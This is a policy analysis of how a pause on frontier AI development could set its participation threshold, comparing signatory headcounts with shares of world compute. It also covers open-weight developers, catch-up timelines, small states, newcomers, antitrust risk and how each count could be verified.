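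Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, model such bargaining between countries that differ. Requiring every country to join would be efficient, but a country with enough bargaining power over the rule can obtain a threshold that lets it free ride. E could try this by insisting on a threshold of 96 per cent instead of 100. A, B, C and D would then all have to join, and E could stay out. E would get 76.8 instead of 76, and A's gain would fall from 10 to 6.8.

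## How does each rule treat open-weight developers and others with little compute?

Neither a share rule nor a headcount rule deals well with a developer that is close to the frontier but has few chips. Suppose E, with 4 per cent of compute, is three months behind A and publishes the weights of every model it trains. The other four parties can meet a threshold of 50, 75 or 90 per cent without E. Under a "three of five" rule, E's signature counts as much as A's, but A, B and C can still start the pause while E keeps training and publishing.

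The problem is smaller if the parties are states. China's ratification would bind every Chinese developer, including those with few chips, and a threshold above 90 per cent of compute would be hard to reach without China. The problem is most serious when companies sign for themselves, or when a state with capable developers stays out.

### How far behind they are

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the top open-weight scores on 3 December 2026 and looked up when a closed model first reached them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compared only publicly available models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

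Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly longer than in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months. Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

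If a share rule measured compute by who owns it, Amazon's signature would count for far more than Moonshot's, even though Moonshot's best open model is about three months ahead of Amazon's.

Epoch AI also estimates how much compute some developers used to train their models. The last column below shows Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute (operations) | Score |
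|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | Open | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

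Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well, with less than a tenth of the training compute. If Moonshot's chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, about 1,700 H100s could have finished the training run in a hundred days. That is about 0.01 per cent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in the world. The figure leaves out experiments, failed runs and the chips that serve customers, but even if those took ten times as much compute as the training run, Moonshot's share would be only about 0.1 per cent.

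The four open-weight models in the table each took between 10^24 and 10^25 operations to train. A pause with a limit of 10^24, as Miotti and Scher and colleagues propose, would have prevented all four. A limit of 10^26 would have allowed them, so their developers could have signed and carried on much as before.

These developers are also trying to get bigger. DeepSeek and Z.ai are building gigawatt-scale data centres, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), a Chinese news report. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in 2026. It is unclear how long they can keep this up, because the three companies' combined annualised revenue was about $2 billion, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together.

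### Learning from the leaders' models

Some developers save compute through distillation, in which they send many questions to a stronger model and train their own model to give similar answers. They get some of the benefit of the stronger model's developer's experiments without repeating them.

It is unclear how much of the open-weight developers' progress comes from training on American models. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this, but *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who said it was not the only explanation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models to Chinese talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic has good information about its own customers, but it also has a commercial interest in this argument because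 it sells some of the models it wants to protect.

Developers may be relying less on distillation. Huxiu describes Kimi K3, released in 2026, as a move away from "distillation plus reinforcement learning" and towards much larger-scale pretraining. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

A pause would limit what outsiders could gain from distillation, because once the leaders stopped training, there would be no newer models to learn from. Outsiders could still distil the models that members kept on sale, which might bring them up to the paused frontier, but they would have to do most of the work of going beyond it themselves. Members could slow them further by keeping their strongest models private.

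### A formula for catching up

A high compute share can still leave enough compute outside for non-members to catch up quickly. Suppose members hold a share s of the world's compute when the pause starts, and reaching their current capability took a fraction f of it. Outsiders start with 1 − s. If their compute grows g-fold a year, they have (1 − s) × g^t after t years. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability a-fold a year, the amount they need falls to f ÷ a^t. The two are equal after

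t = ln(f ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln(g × a) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

If f = 0.2, g = 2 and a = 6, and members hold 90 per cent of compute, outsiders start with half of what they need. Growing compute and better algorithms together multiply outsiders' effective compute by 12 each year, so they have enough after ln 2 ÷ ln 12 = 0.28 years, or about 3 months. If members hold 99 per cent, outsiders start with a twentieth of what they need and take about 14 months. If members hold 80 per cent or less, outsiders have enough on the first day.

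With these numbers, A, B and C could pause under the 90 per cent rule for a little under four months before D and E could catch up by combining their 9 per cent. Under the earlier payoffs, A, B and C each gained from the pause, but A gained only 2.8, so it would have little reason to stay in once D and E were about to overtake it.

Setting f at 0.2 probably makes the share rule look better than it is. OpenAI's total use in December 2025, including the chips that served customers, was about 10 per cent of the world's compute. If f is 0.1, outsiders with 10 per cent have enough compute immediately, and outsiders with 1 per cent take 11 months. If f counted only GPT-5's final training run, it would be about 0.001, and outsiders with 1 per cent would have ten times what they need. An f of 0.001 is too low for a developer that has to work out the method itself, but it may be closer to the truth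 for one that can copy most of it.

If everyone's compute grows at the same rate, the formula gives the delay between a leader and a follower whether or not the leader has paused, so it can also be compared with today's lag. For China, with about 10 per cent of the world's compute, it gives about 3 months, very close to Raschka's 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But this assumes that Moonshot has all of China's chips. If it had a tenth of them, the formula would give 14 months. The real lag is much shorter, so f is probably lower for a follower, or Moonshot has gained a lot from other developers' work.

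Doubling each year is a reasonable guess for g in the short run. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, forecasts that China's capital spending on AI will double to 932 billion yuan in 2026 and exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. The 2027 rise would be much smaller, at least 29 per cent, but spending is only a rough guide to g because chips also improve.

The pause itself could raise g, because if members bought fewer chips, manufacturers would have more to sell to everyone else. An embargo that stopped all growth in outside compute would reduce g to 1, but it would extend the 3 months only to about 5, and the 14 months to 20, because algorithms would keep improving.

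### How fast algorithms improve

The value of 6 for a comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a training method, so the differences between them show how much extra compute raises capability.

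On average, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) raised capability by 0.168 units. The best models also improved by 0.297 units a year beyond what their additional compute could explain. To gain 0.297 units from compute alone, a developer would need about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

This is very uncertain, with a range of 1 to 50 across the three families. Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate was 9, with a range of 3 to 40. They also left out distilled models, so a developer that distils could improve faster than they estimated.

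In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the training limit in the earlier example would not have stopped them.

Patel and Han (2026) give a much lower estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using up to 10^19 operations. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it misses the gains from training models to reason.

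Small runs may also understate progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little or even do harm at small scale, and become more useful as training runs grow. This helps a pause, because outsiders with few chips would benefit less from these algorithms. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test how much the rate of progress depends on scale.

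The table shows how many months outsiders would need for different values of a, with f = 0.2 and g = 2.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (a) | Members hold 90% | Members hold 95% | Members hold 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 12 | 24 | 52 |
| 1.9 | 6 | 12 | 27 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 50 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Even with no algorithmic progress, a 90 per cent threshold protects members for only a year. A 99 per cent threshold protects them for anywhere from eight months to more than four years, so no one could be confident that a given share would protect members for, say, two years.

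### Would outsiders really progress that fast?

The formula assumes that outsiders pool their chips. If ten developers with 1 per cent each stay out and work separately, each needs 14 months instead of the 3 they would need together. Rivals would not normally share their chips, and they would have to turn away customers to use all their chips for training. But a government could make them cooperate, or one developer could rent from the others, so it would be safest to treat the outsiders in one country as a single pool.

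The formula also assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old pace after the leading developers stop. This assumption is harder to defend, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Anthropic argues that algorithmic improvements multiply the value of compute but do not replace it, because a developer with more chips can find more improvements by running more experiments. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

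*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If outsiders had as much research labour as the whole field had before the pause, but only 1 per cent of the compute, their algorithms would at first improve at about 13 per cent of the old pace (0.01^0.45). Allowing for growth in their compute, they would catch up in about 34 months instead of 14. With 10 per cent of the compute, they would take 6 months instead of 3.

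The best argument for a share rule is that a high share leaves outsiders with fewer chips and also slows their research, though the exponents behind this argument are assumptions. The rule works much better at 99 per cent than at 90.

The effect on developers with little compute also depends on what the pause forbids. If members stopped large training runs but could still do research, they might use their idle chips for experiments. Some of the results would probably leak through publications or departing staff, giving outsiders better algorithms without having to do the research themselves. Tadepalli favours regulating research compute for the related reason that it seems to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

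Compute also limits what outsiders can do with a model once they have it. A group with 1 per cent of the world's chips could build a model as capable as the paused frontier models but run only a small number of copies. This limit matters a lot if the main danger is a large population of AI systems doing research or taking over jobs, but much less if one copy could help someone build a biological weapon.

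### Counting the chips outside

A threshold could instead limit the amount of compute that non-members hold. To keep non-members from catching up for t years, their share on the first day must be no more than f ÷ (g × a)^t. With the original numbers, the limit is 1.7 per cent for a one-year delay and 0.14 per cent for a two-year delay. If the world has 17.1 million H100-equivalents, those limits are about 285,000 and 24,000.

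SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American laboratories in the earlier estimates, used about 620,000. If only SpaceXAI stayed out and the formula was roughly right, members could not count on a full year.

An absolute limit also avoids a flaw in share rules, which members can satisfy by buying more chips. Suppose members hold 15.39 million H100-equivalents, or 90 per cent of the total, and outsiders hold 1.71 million. Members could raise their share to 95 per cent by buying another 17.1 million, but outsiders would have as many chips as before and would need the same time to catch up. A stricter share threshold, though meant to slow AI development, would therefore encourage members to more than double their compute.

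A limit on outside compute is hard to apply because it requires an estimate of the chips held by the parties least willing to report them. Epoch AI estimated China's smuggled chips alone at 660,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the limit for a one-year delay. The limit would also have to fall every year, as better algorithms let outsiders do more with the same chips.

Members could try to slow outsiders' progress by other means. Anthropic estimates that tighter export controls and action against distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months over China. That lead would give democratic countries more time to slow down without Chinese participation, but these measures would not restrain an American open-weight developer that refused to join.

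### Weights that are already public

The formula covers new training. Models that are already public are a separate problem, because developers who sign cannot recall them. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune it, or train it a little further for a particular purpose, usually with far less compute than it takes to build a model from scratch. Anthropic points out that users can also remove the developer's safeguards.

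Neither rule works well for open-weight developers and others with little compute. There are too many of them to sign an agreement, and nobody has a list of them. If each counted as a party, the number of signatories would be meaningless. A compute-share rule would barely count them, because most have very few chips.

Old models can also become the basis for better ones. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight models that had been through reasoning training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose over time, at about 52 per cent of the pace of the best open-weight models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent.

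If that pattern held during a pause, developers could make perhaps half the usual progress without new pretraining, by working on base models that anyone can download. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies beyond open-weight models. The later stages of training can also take a lot of compute, so a limit on total training operations might cover some of this work if it included the operations used to train the base model.

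When an open-weight developer signs can matter more than how much compute it has. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, when the model was 64 days behind the public frontier. If Moonshot had joined a pause in October that banned such releases, outsiders would have had to start from a weaker model. If it joined in December, the pause could stop only the next release. Under either rule, Moonshot's signature would count for as much in December as in October.

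Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models private. That would shrink the problem over time, but Moonshot's November release shows that the move is far from complete.

### What open-weight developers and their defenders want

Supporters of open weights have mostly argued against restrictions on publishing, which is a different question from whether to pause. On 24 July 2026, Microsoft led an open letter that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter's argument that closed models can also fail or be misused, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". Outside researchers can examine open models and find their weaknesses. The letter also defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique.

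Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied three days later, calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but saying the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban during the summer and decided against it.

A developer can support both open weights and a slower pace. OpenAI signed the July letter, and its chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier* the same month. But the concern about concentration in the letter applies directly to a share rule, which would let the few companies with the most chips decide when everyone else's commitment takes effect. A headcount would give smaller developers more say, so they might trust it more.

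Mozilla emphasises people who have little to do with the frontier, such as a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori and East African farmers who use a phone to diagnose diseased cassava. A pause with a high training limit would not affect them, but a general ban on open weights would. An agreement that restricted the publication of weights would therefore need to cover only models above a stated level of capability.

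Developers such as Moonshot have more to lose from a pause that froze every company at its current level, because it would keep them permanently behind. They could reasonably refuse. They might accept a pause that let them catch up with the leaders before stopping. This would add fairly little risk if they would reach that level within months anyway, provided they agreed not to publish the weights of the models that reached it.

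## How does each rule treat small states and new entrants?

Most states have no frontier developer and few or no AI chips. A headcount rule gives each of them the same weight as the United States, while a share rule gives most of them none.

Suppose the five parties are states, and five more states, F to J, have no AI compute. If any three states can start the pause, F, G and H can start one that stops no chips. Requiring six of the ten states keeps the old proportion of three in five, but E and F to J could still start the pause with only 4 per cent of compute between them. Under either headcount rule, A's Shapley–Shubik index falls from 1/5 to 1/10, although the distribution of compute hasn't changed. Under a share rule, F to J have an index of zero at every threshold, even at 100 per cent, where E has as much power as A.

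### Hosts and suppliers

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, an early map of AI compute by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, lists the Nvidia chips that six leading cloud companies offered in each country in October 2023. Thirty countries, counting Hong Kong separately, had at least one location with AI chips. Seventeen had the A100 or the H100, then the best chips for training. The other 13 had only the V100, which dates from 2017.

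The same team's later count found AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only one in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. The earlier census had also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so either the team adopted a stricter test or those countries dropped out as their chips aged.

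On these figures, at least 160 of the 193 members of the United Nations host no public cloud AI compute. If a treaty needed 50 ratifications, as the nuclear weapons ban did, fewer than a third of those states could bring it into force without any host. If the threshold were instead 97, a majority of UN members, all 33 hosts could ratify and still have to wait for at least 64 states with almost nothing to pause.

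The census lacks the figures needed for a share rule because it counts locations rather than chips. The United States and China have 48 of the 132 locations in the later count, or 36 per cent, but 82 per cent of the compute added since 2022. The census also excludes companies' private clusters.

A state's weight under a share rule depends on what the rule counts. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish between the compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that sell the chips. The United Arab Emirates could rank high on the first measure and low on the other two. The 2023 census found no AI chips in the country's three cloud locations, but in 2025 the UAE agreed with the United States to build a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could become one of the largest in the world.

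D was in a similar position in the earlier example, in which A's companies kept 20 per cent of all compute in D's data centres. Counted by owner, D has 5 per cent of compute and an index of 1/12 under the 75 per cent rule. Counted by host, it has 25 per cent and A has 50. A and D can then start the pause together, but without D all four others must join, so D's index rises to 3/10.

As Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out, a state can enforce its rules much more easily on a data centre inside its borders than on one abroad, which is a good reason to give weight to host states. But if hosting brings votes, states have a reason to attract chips before the count, and A could take away D's votes by moving its own chips home.

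Supplier states have the reverse problem. The 2023 census found a single location with AI chips in Taiwan, and it offered only V100s. Taiwan would have almost no weight in a count of installed compute, and South Korea and the Netherlands would have little more. Under a count of chip supply, any of the three could have a veto, depending on which stage of production is counted.

A supplier can also slow the growth of outside compute, but its own stock of chips does not reflect this ability. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could be effective without worldwide adoption. But under the earlier catch-up formula, even a complete embargo would delay outsiders by only a few months, so it would not make up for A's absence.

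The suppliers would also have to stop selling to countries that hadn't signed. Otherwise the Netherlands could satisfy a supply threshold by signing while ASML kept shipping machines to those countries.

### Who should have a say

The case for giving small states a say is that they share the risk, even if they own few chips. If someone used a frontier model to start a pandemic, people in Peru would be in as much danger as people in California. People in Peru would also lose out if a pause delayed new medicines.

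The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a version of this argument against Amodei's plan, which begins with democratic countries. It calls for a UN General Assembly process on how to verify what frontier developers are doing. It would also give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.

A state can have a say in the rules without any influence over when they start to bind. Developing countries helped to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol and could vote at its meetings, but their emissions did not count towards the 55 per cent threshold. A pause agreement could likewise give every member one vote on the safety tests and still measure participation by compute.

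Small states would probably gain more from a compute-share threshold than from a headcount. If F, G and H want protection from A's models, a headcount threshold that they can meet by themselves would let the treaty take effect without protecting them.

The two kinds of say are hard to separate, though. Under a share rule, A could refuse to sign until the others weakened the tests, but F could not make the same threat because the pause could start without it. Finalizing the text before anyone signs would help a little, but A would know during the negotiations that the others needed its signature.

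F's claim is strongest when the agreement penalises outsiders. A pause that binds only its members places no obligations on F. But the draft treaties from MIRI and its allies would deny AI chips to non-members, and a state facing that penalty could fairly object to a threshold that two other states can meet without it.

### Proposals for middle powers

Middle powers have sizeable economies but little prospect of leading the AI race alone. A group of researchers has proposed a treaty against superintelligence that these countries could start without the United States or China. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population.

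No state could meet this threshold alone, since even India and China each have less than 20 per cent of the world's people. India and the European Union could meet it together, with a little over 20 per cent of GDP and about 23 per cent of the population. At least 82 per cent of the compute added since 2022 would then be outside the treaty.

That matters less than it would for an ordinary pause, because the treaty's first purpose would be to put pressure on outsiders. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and imports of AI services, and the penalties would grow as outsiders did more dangerous research. GDP is a reasonable guide to how much such restrictions would hurt. But the United States could press members to leave one at a time, and a coalition that had only just passed 20 per cent would lose most of its population if India left.

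Middle powers could also try to reach the frontier themselves. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that Europe and other "bridge powers" (mid-sized economies with substantial AI capabilities) could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling their existing and planned data centres, but would need much more investment to keep up. Forethought, a research organisation, advises against trying, because catching up with the United States looks very hard. It recommends building factories, robots and semiconductors instead, which would give middle powers some leverage over whoever has the best AI.

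A pause would make the *Blueprint* plan easier because the frontier would stop moving. On the earlier assumptions, if A and B paused, C, D and E could pool their 15 per cent of compute and catch up in about six weeks. Any rule for a pause therefore has to deal with developers that do not yet exist when the negotiators write it.

### Newcomers and the base date

If compute shares are fixed at a base date, a developer founded later has no share. Elon Musk founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023, so a table of compute from the end of 2022 would have left it out. Three years later it was one of the five leading American laboratories. Everyone in the table could have joined a pause, bringing the recorded share to 100 per cent, while SpaceXAI continued training. A newcomer without a share cannot block the pause by refusing to sign, but its signature would not count towards the threshold either.

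An agreement could instead use rolling shares, which members recalculate as holdings change. Suppose members hold 90 of the world's 100 units of compute and freeze their holdings when the pause starts. Outsiders then increase their holdings from 10 units to 30. The world total rises to 120, and the members' share falls from 90 per cent to 75 per cent (90 ÷ 120), although no member has left.

If the pause lapses when the share drops below the threshold, it may not last long. The table assumes that members' compute stays at 90 units while outside compute starts at 10 and doubles every year.

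| Threshold | Outside compute that brings members down to it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15.9 units | 8 months |
| 80% | 22.5 units | 14 months |
| 75% | 30 units | 19 months |
| 50% | 90 units | 38 months |

An outsider could deliberately end the pause by buying chips. Members could respond only by buying more themselves, and to stay at 90 per cent they would need nine new units for every one that outsiders added. When outsiders reached 30 units, members would need 270, three times the 90 they had when they agreed to freeze.

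Members whose rivals have tripled their compute may be right to want to leave, and a fixed table of compute shares would never show the change. One compromise is to use a fixed table to start the pause and a recount every six months or so to decide whether to continue. Members could vote after each recount, so that an outsider's purchases would not end the pause automatically.

Drafters also have to decide how much a newcomer may build after it joins. If everyone freezes at current holdings, a small newcomer stays small until the pause ends, so it has little reason to sign. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low consumption an extra ten years before its limits applied. A pause could offer newcomers a similar grace period, but it would have to be far shorter.

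Under a headcount rule, the effect of new entrants depends on the threshold. A threshold of "any three frontier developers" gets easier to meet each time another company qualifies, but "all frontier developers" gets harder because each new company gains a veto.

### Splitting and merging

A company can change the signatory count by reorganising. If the parties are companies and A splits into three, with 30, 20 and 20 per cent of compute, the new companies can meet a threshold of three signatories by themselves. A share rule is harder to game in this way, because the three still hold 70 per cent between them.

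A merger can make a headcount harder to meet. If C, D and E become one company, only three parties remain, so a rule requiring three signatories now needs all of them to sign. A and B each gain a veto. The merged company has 15 per cent of compute, the same share that C, D and E had in total.

Companies also reorganise for ordinary reasons. Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023, which would have reduced a count of laboratories by one without changing who owned the chips.

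If A splits into two independent companies, the total share stays the same, but power under a share rule changes because control of the chips has changed hands. With a threshold of 50 per cent, A can start or block the pause alone while it holds 70 per cent. After a split into two companies with 35 per cent each, neither company could start or block it alone.

A headcount of companies needs a rule on common ownership. The rule would treat all companies under the same control as one party, where control means holding more than half of the votes or the power to appoint most of the board. The parent's signature would bind every subsidiary. Any business that a member sold or spun off would also stay bound, so a company could not sign, move its chips into a new company and continue training there.

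Climate treaties have a similar rule for states. The European Union joined the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement alongside its member countries, but its ratification did not count in addition to theirs toward the 55 required.

Minority stakes are hard to classify. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of it. A majority-control test would count the two companies as separate parties, while a 25 per cent ownership threshold would count them as one. Majority control is probably the better test, because a shareholder with a quarter of a company usually can't order it to stop training.

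### The charge that a pause is a cartel

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, responded to Amodei's September essay by warning that a handful of leading companies in one country would agree on both the safety standards and the speed limit for everyone (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez calls this a cartel. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. He compares Amodei's plan with the US Securities and Exchange Commission's decision in 1975 to recognise three credit-rating firms. The commission published no criteria for a fourth to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. Those firms later gave top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

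The comparison fits a named-party rule best, since that rule has no criteria for adding a name to the list. It also fits a share rule that counts only the compute of the five leading American laboratories, because those five could start the pause without anyone else's agreement. It fits a share rule that counts all installed compute less well, since the five could not reach half of the total by themselves.

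Gomez has a commercial interest in distrust of American laboratories. Cohere presents itself to customers as a sovereign alternative to American AI providers, according to Riehl (2026) in *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. But others share his concern. Critics fear that a slowdown would consolidate the power of the frontier laboratories just as others are trying to catch up, according to Allyn (2026) in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

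A pause that binds only the leaders lets their smaller rivals catch up. The leaders keep their advantage if the limits also apply to the companies behind them, or if outsiders cannot get chips or cloud access. A high compute-share threshold makes that more likely, because it requires more of those companies to join.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which already follows the testing practices it wants the government to require of everyone. Karpf thinks the industry should not police itself at all. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for outside evaluators, and Karpf replies that banks admit them only because the government requires it.

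These criticisms have partial answers. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort with government support, not a private deal. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a standards body to test models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that the idea came from an essay by Hassabis, who proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission and publishes its standards for admission. Published standards would address Gomez's point about the rating firms, but not his complaint that one country would be in charge.

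### Would an agreement to pause be legal?

Companies that agreed to pause could also break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach known as the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are the standard example. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause would take the same form, since rival companies would be promising each other to hold back new models.

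According to Felstead, the risk depends on the design of the coordinated pausing scheme, in which a failed safety test triggers the pause. Developers who each decide independently to stop run little risk because they have not agreed to anything. A formal agreement to pause together carries the most risk. Separate contracts with the same auditor are easier to defend, though one developer's failed test would still stop another's work.

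A participation threshold pushes companies towards legally riskier versions of a pause. If C promises to pause once A and B have promised too, its decision openly depends on theirs, which is good evidence of an agreement. If a court did weigh benefits against harms, a high share of compute would probably count against the members. A pause covering 90 per cent of compute would restrain far more competition than one by C, D and E covering 15 per cent, though it would also slow development far more.

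Safety may not work as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient towards a pause, since the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government did not.

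Altman has said that OpenAI does not need an antitrust exemption before it addresses safety. That is true of steps a company can take alone, such as admitting outside evaluators, but much less clear for a joint limit on development.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. He also considers new laws modelled on existing ones for information sharing and joint research. The cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

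Felstead's position is closer to Gomez's than this may suggest. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies and wants a narrow one, with conditions to stop them from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. These could include published criteria for joining and a ban on discussing prices or customers.

Penalties for outsiders would create a further legal risk. If the largest cloud companies agreed among themselves to refuse frontier training runs to any developer that had not joined the pause, that developer could sue them for organising a boycott, and American courts have held some boycotts illegal per se. A government could require the same refusal by statute or through its export licences without exposing the companies to that claim. This favours leaving the penalties to states, even if companies are counted as the participants in the pause.

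## Which count is easier to verify?

Signatures are much easier to count than chips. But the members of a pause would also have to check that nobody was still training, so they would need to find the chips under either rule.

| Question | Under a headcount | Under a share rule |
|---|---|---|
| Have enough parties joined? | Count signatures from eligible parties | Estimate members' compute and the world total |
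| Is participation still high enough? | Check for withdrawals | Estimate both figures again |
| Are members really pausing? | Find members' chips and check what they are doing | The same |

### Counting signatures

A treaty's depositary publishes a list of the states that have ratified it, so anyone can check whether the fiftieth has joined. A state must also give formal notice to leave, so the depositary can easily keep the count up to date.

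Companies are harder to count, because someone has to decide which of them are frontier developers. An agreement could include any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but according to Kaplan, that threshold would miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Developers also rarely publish their training compute, so counting companies this way would still require compute estimates. Test scores are public and easier to check, but they miss models that a company hasn't released. The simplest solution is to list the eligible developers in the agreement and let members vote on additions.

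Members must also know whom a signature binds. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are parts of much larger companies, as Epoch AI points out, so a promise by DeepMind alone might leave another team at Google free to continue. The rule on common ownership described earlier would settle this. Members would need company records to check ownership, and these are fairly good for listed companies and worse for private or state-backed ones. A mistake about one company changes the count by one, and that company's rivals would probably notice the mistake.

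### An error in the denominator

A share rule requires figures for both the members' compute and the world total. Members can declare their chips and open them to inspection, which is a good check on exaggeration because a member that claims 100,000 chips has to show them. But the world total also includes chips held by non-members, who haven't agreed to declare them or allow inspections.

Suppose members hold 90 units of compute and known outsiders hold 10, so the members' measured share is 90 per cent. If outsiders hold another 10 units that nobody has counted, the true total is 110 and the members' true share is about 82 per cent.

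The estimated share is off by only 8 points, but outside compute is twice what the members believed. If reaching the frontier takes 20 units, as in the earlier catch-up example, outsiders with 10 units would need about three months, while those with 20 would have enough on the first day.

Drafters could allow for this by asking for a higher recorded share than they really need.

| Uncounted outside chips, as a percentage of the recorded total | True share when the record shows 90% | Recorded share needed for a true 90% | Highest true share that members could prove |
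|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 3% | 87.4% | 92.7% | 97.1% |
| 5% | 85.7% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| 10% | 81.8% | 99% | 90.9% |

The last column assumes that everyone on record has joined. In the catch-up calculations, a 99 per cent threshold protected members far better than a 90 per cent one. But members could never show that they had met the 99 per cent threshold if uncounted chips might exceed about 1 per cent of the recorded total.

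Chips that members themselves hide have much less effect on the share. If members own 90 of the world's 100 units and declare only 80, the recorded share is 80 out of 90, or 89 per cent, instead of 90 per cent. Members then have 10 secret units they could use to break the pause. A high recorded share is therefore poor evidence that members are complying.

### Sales and production records

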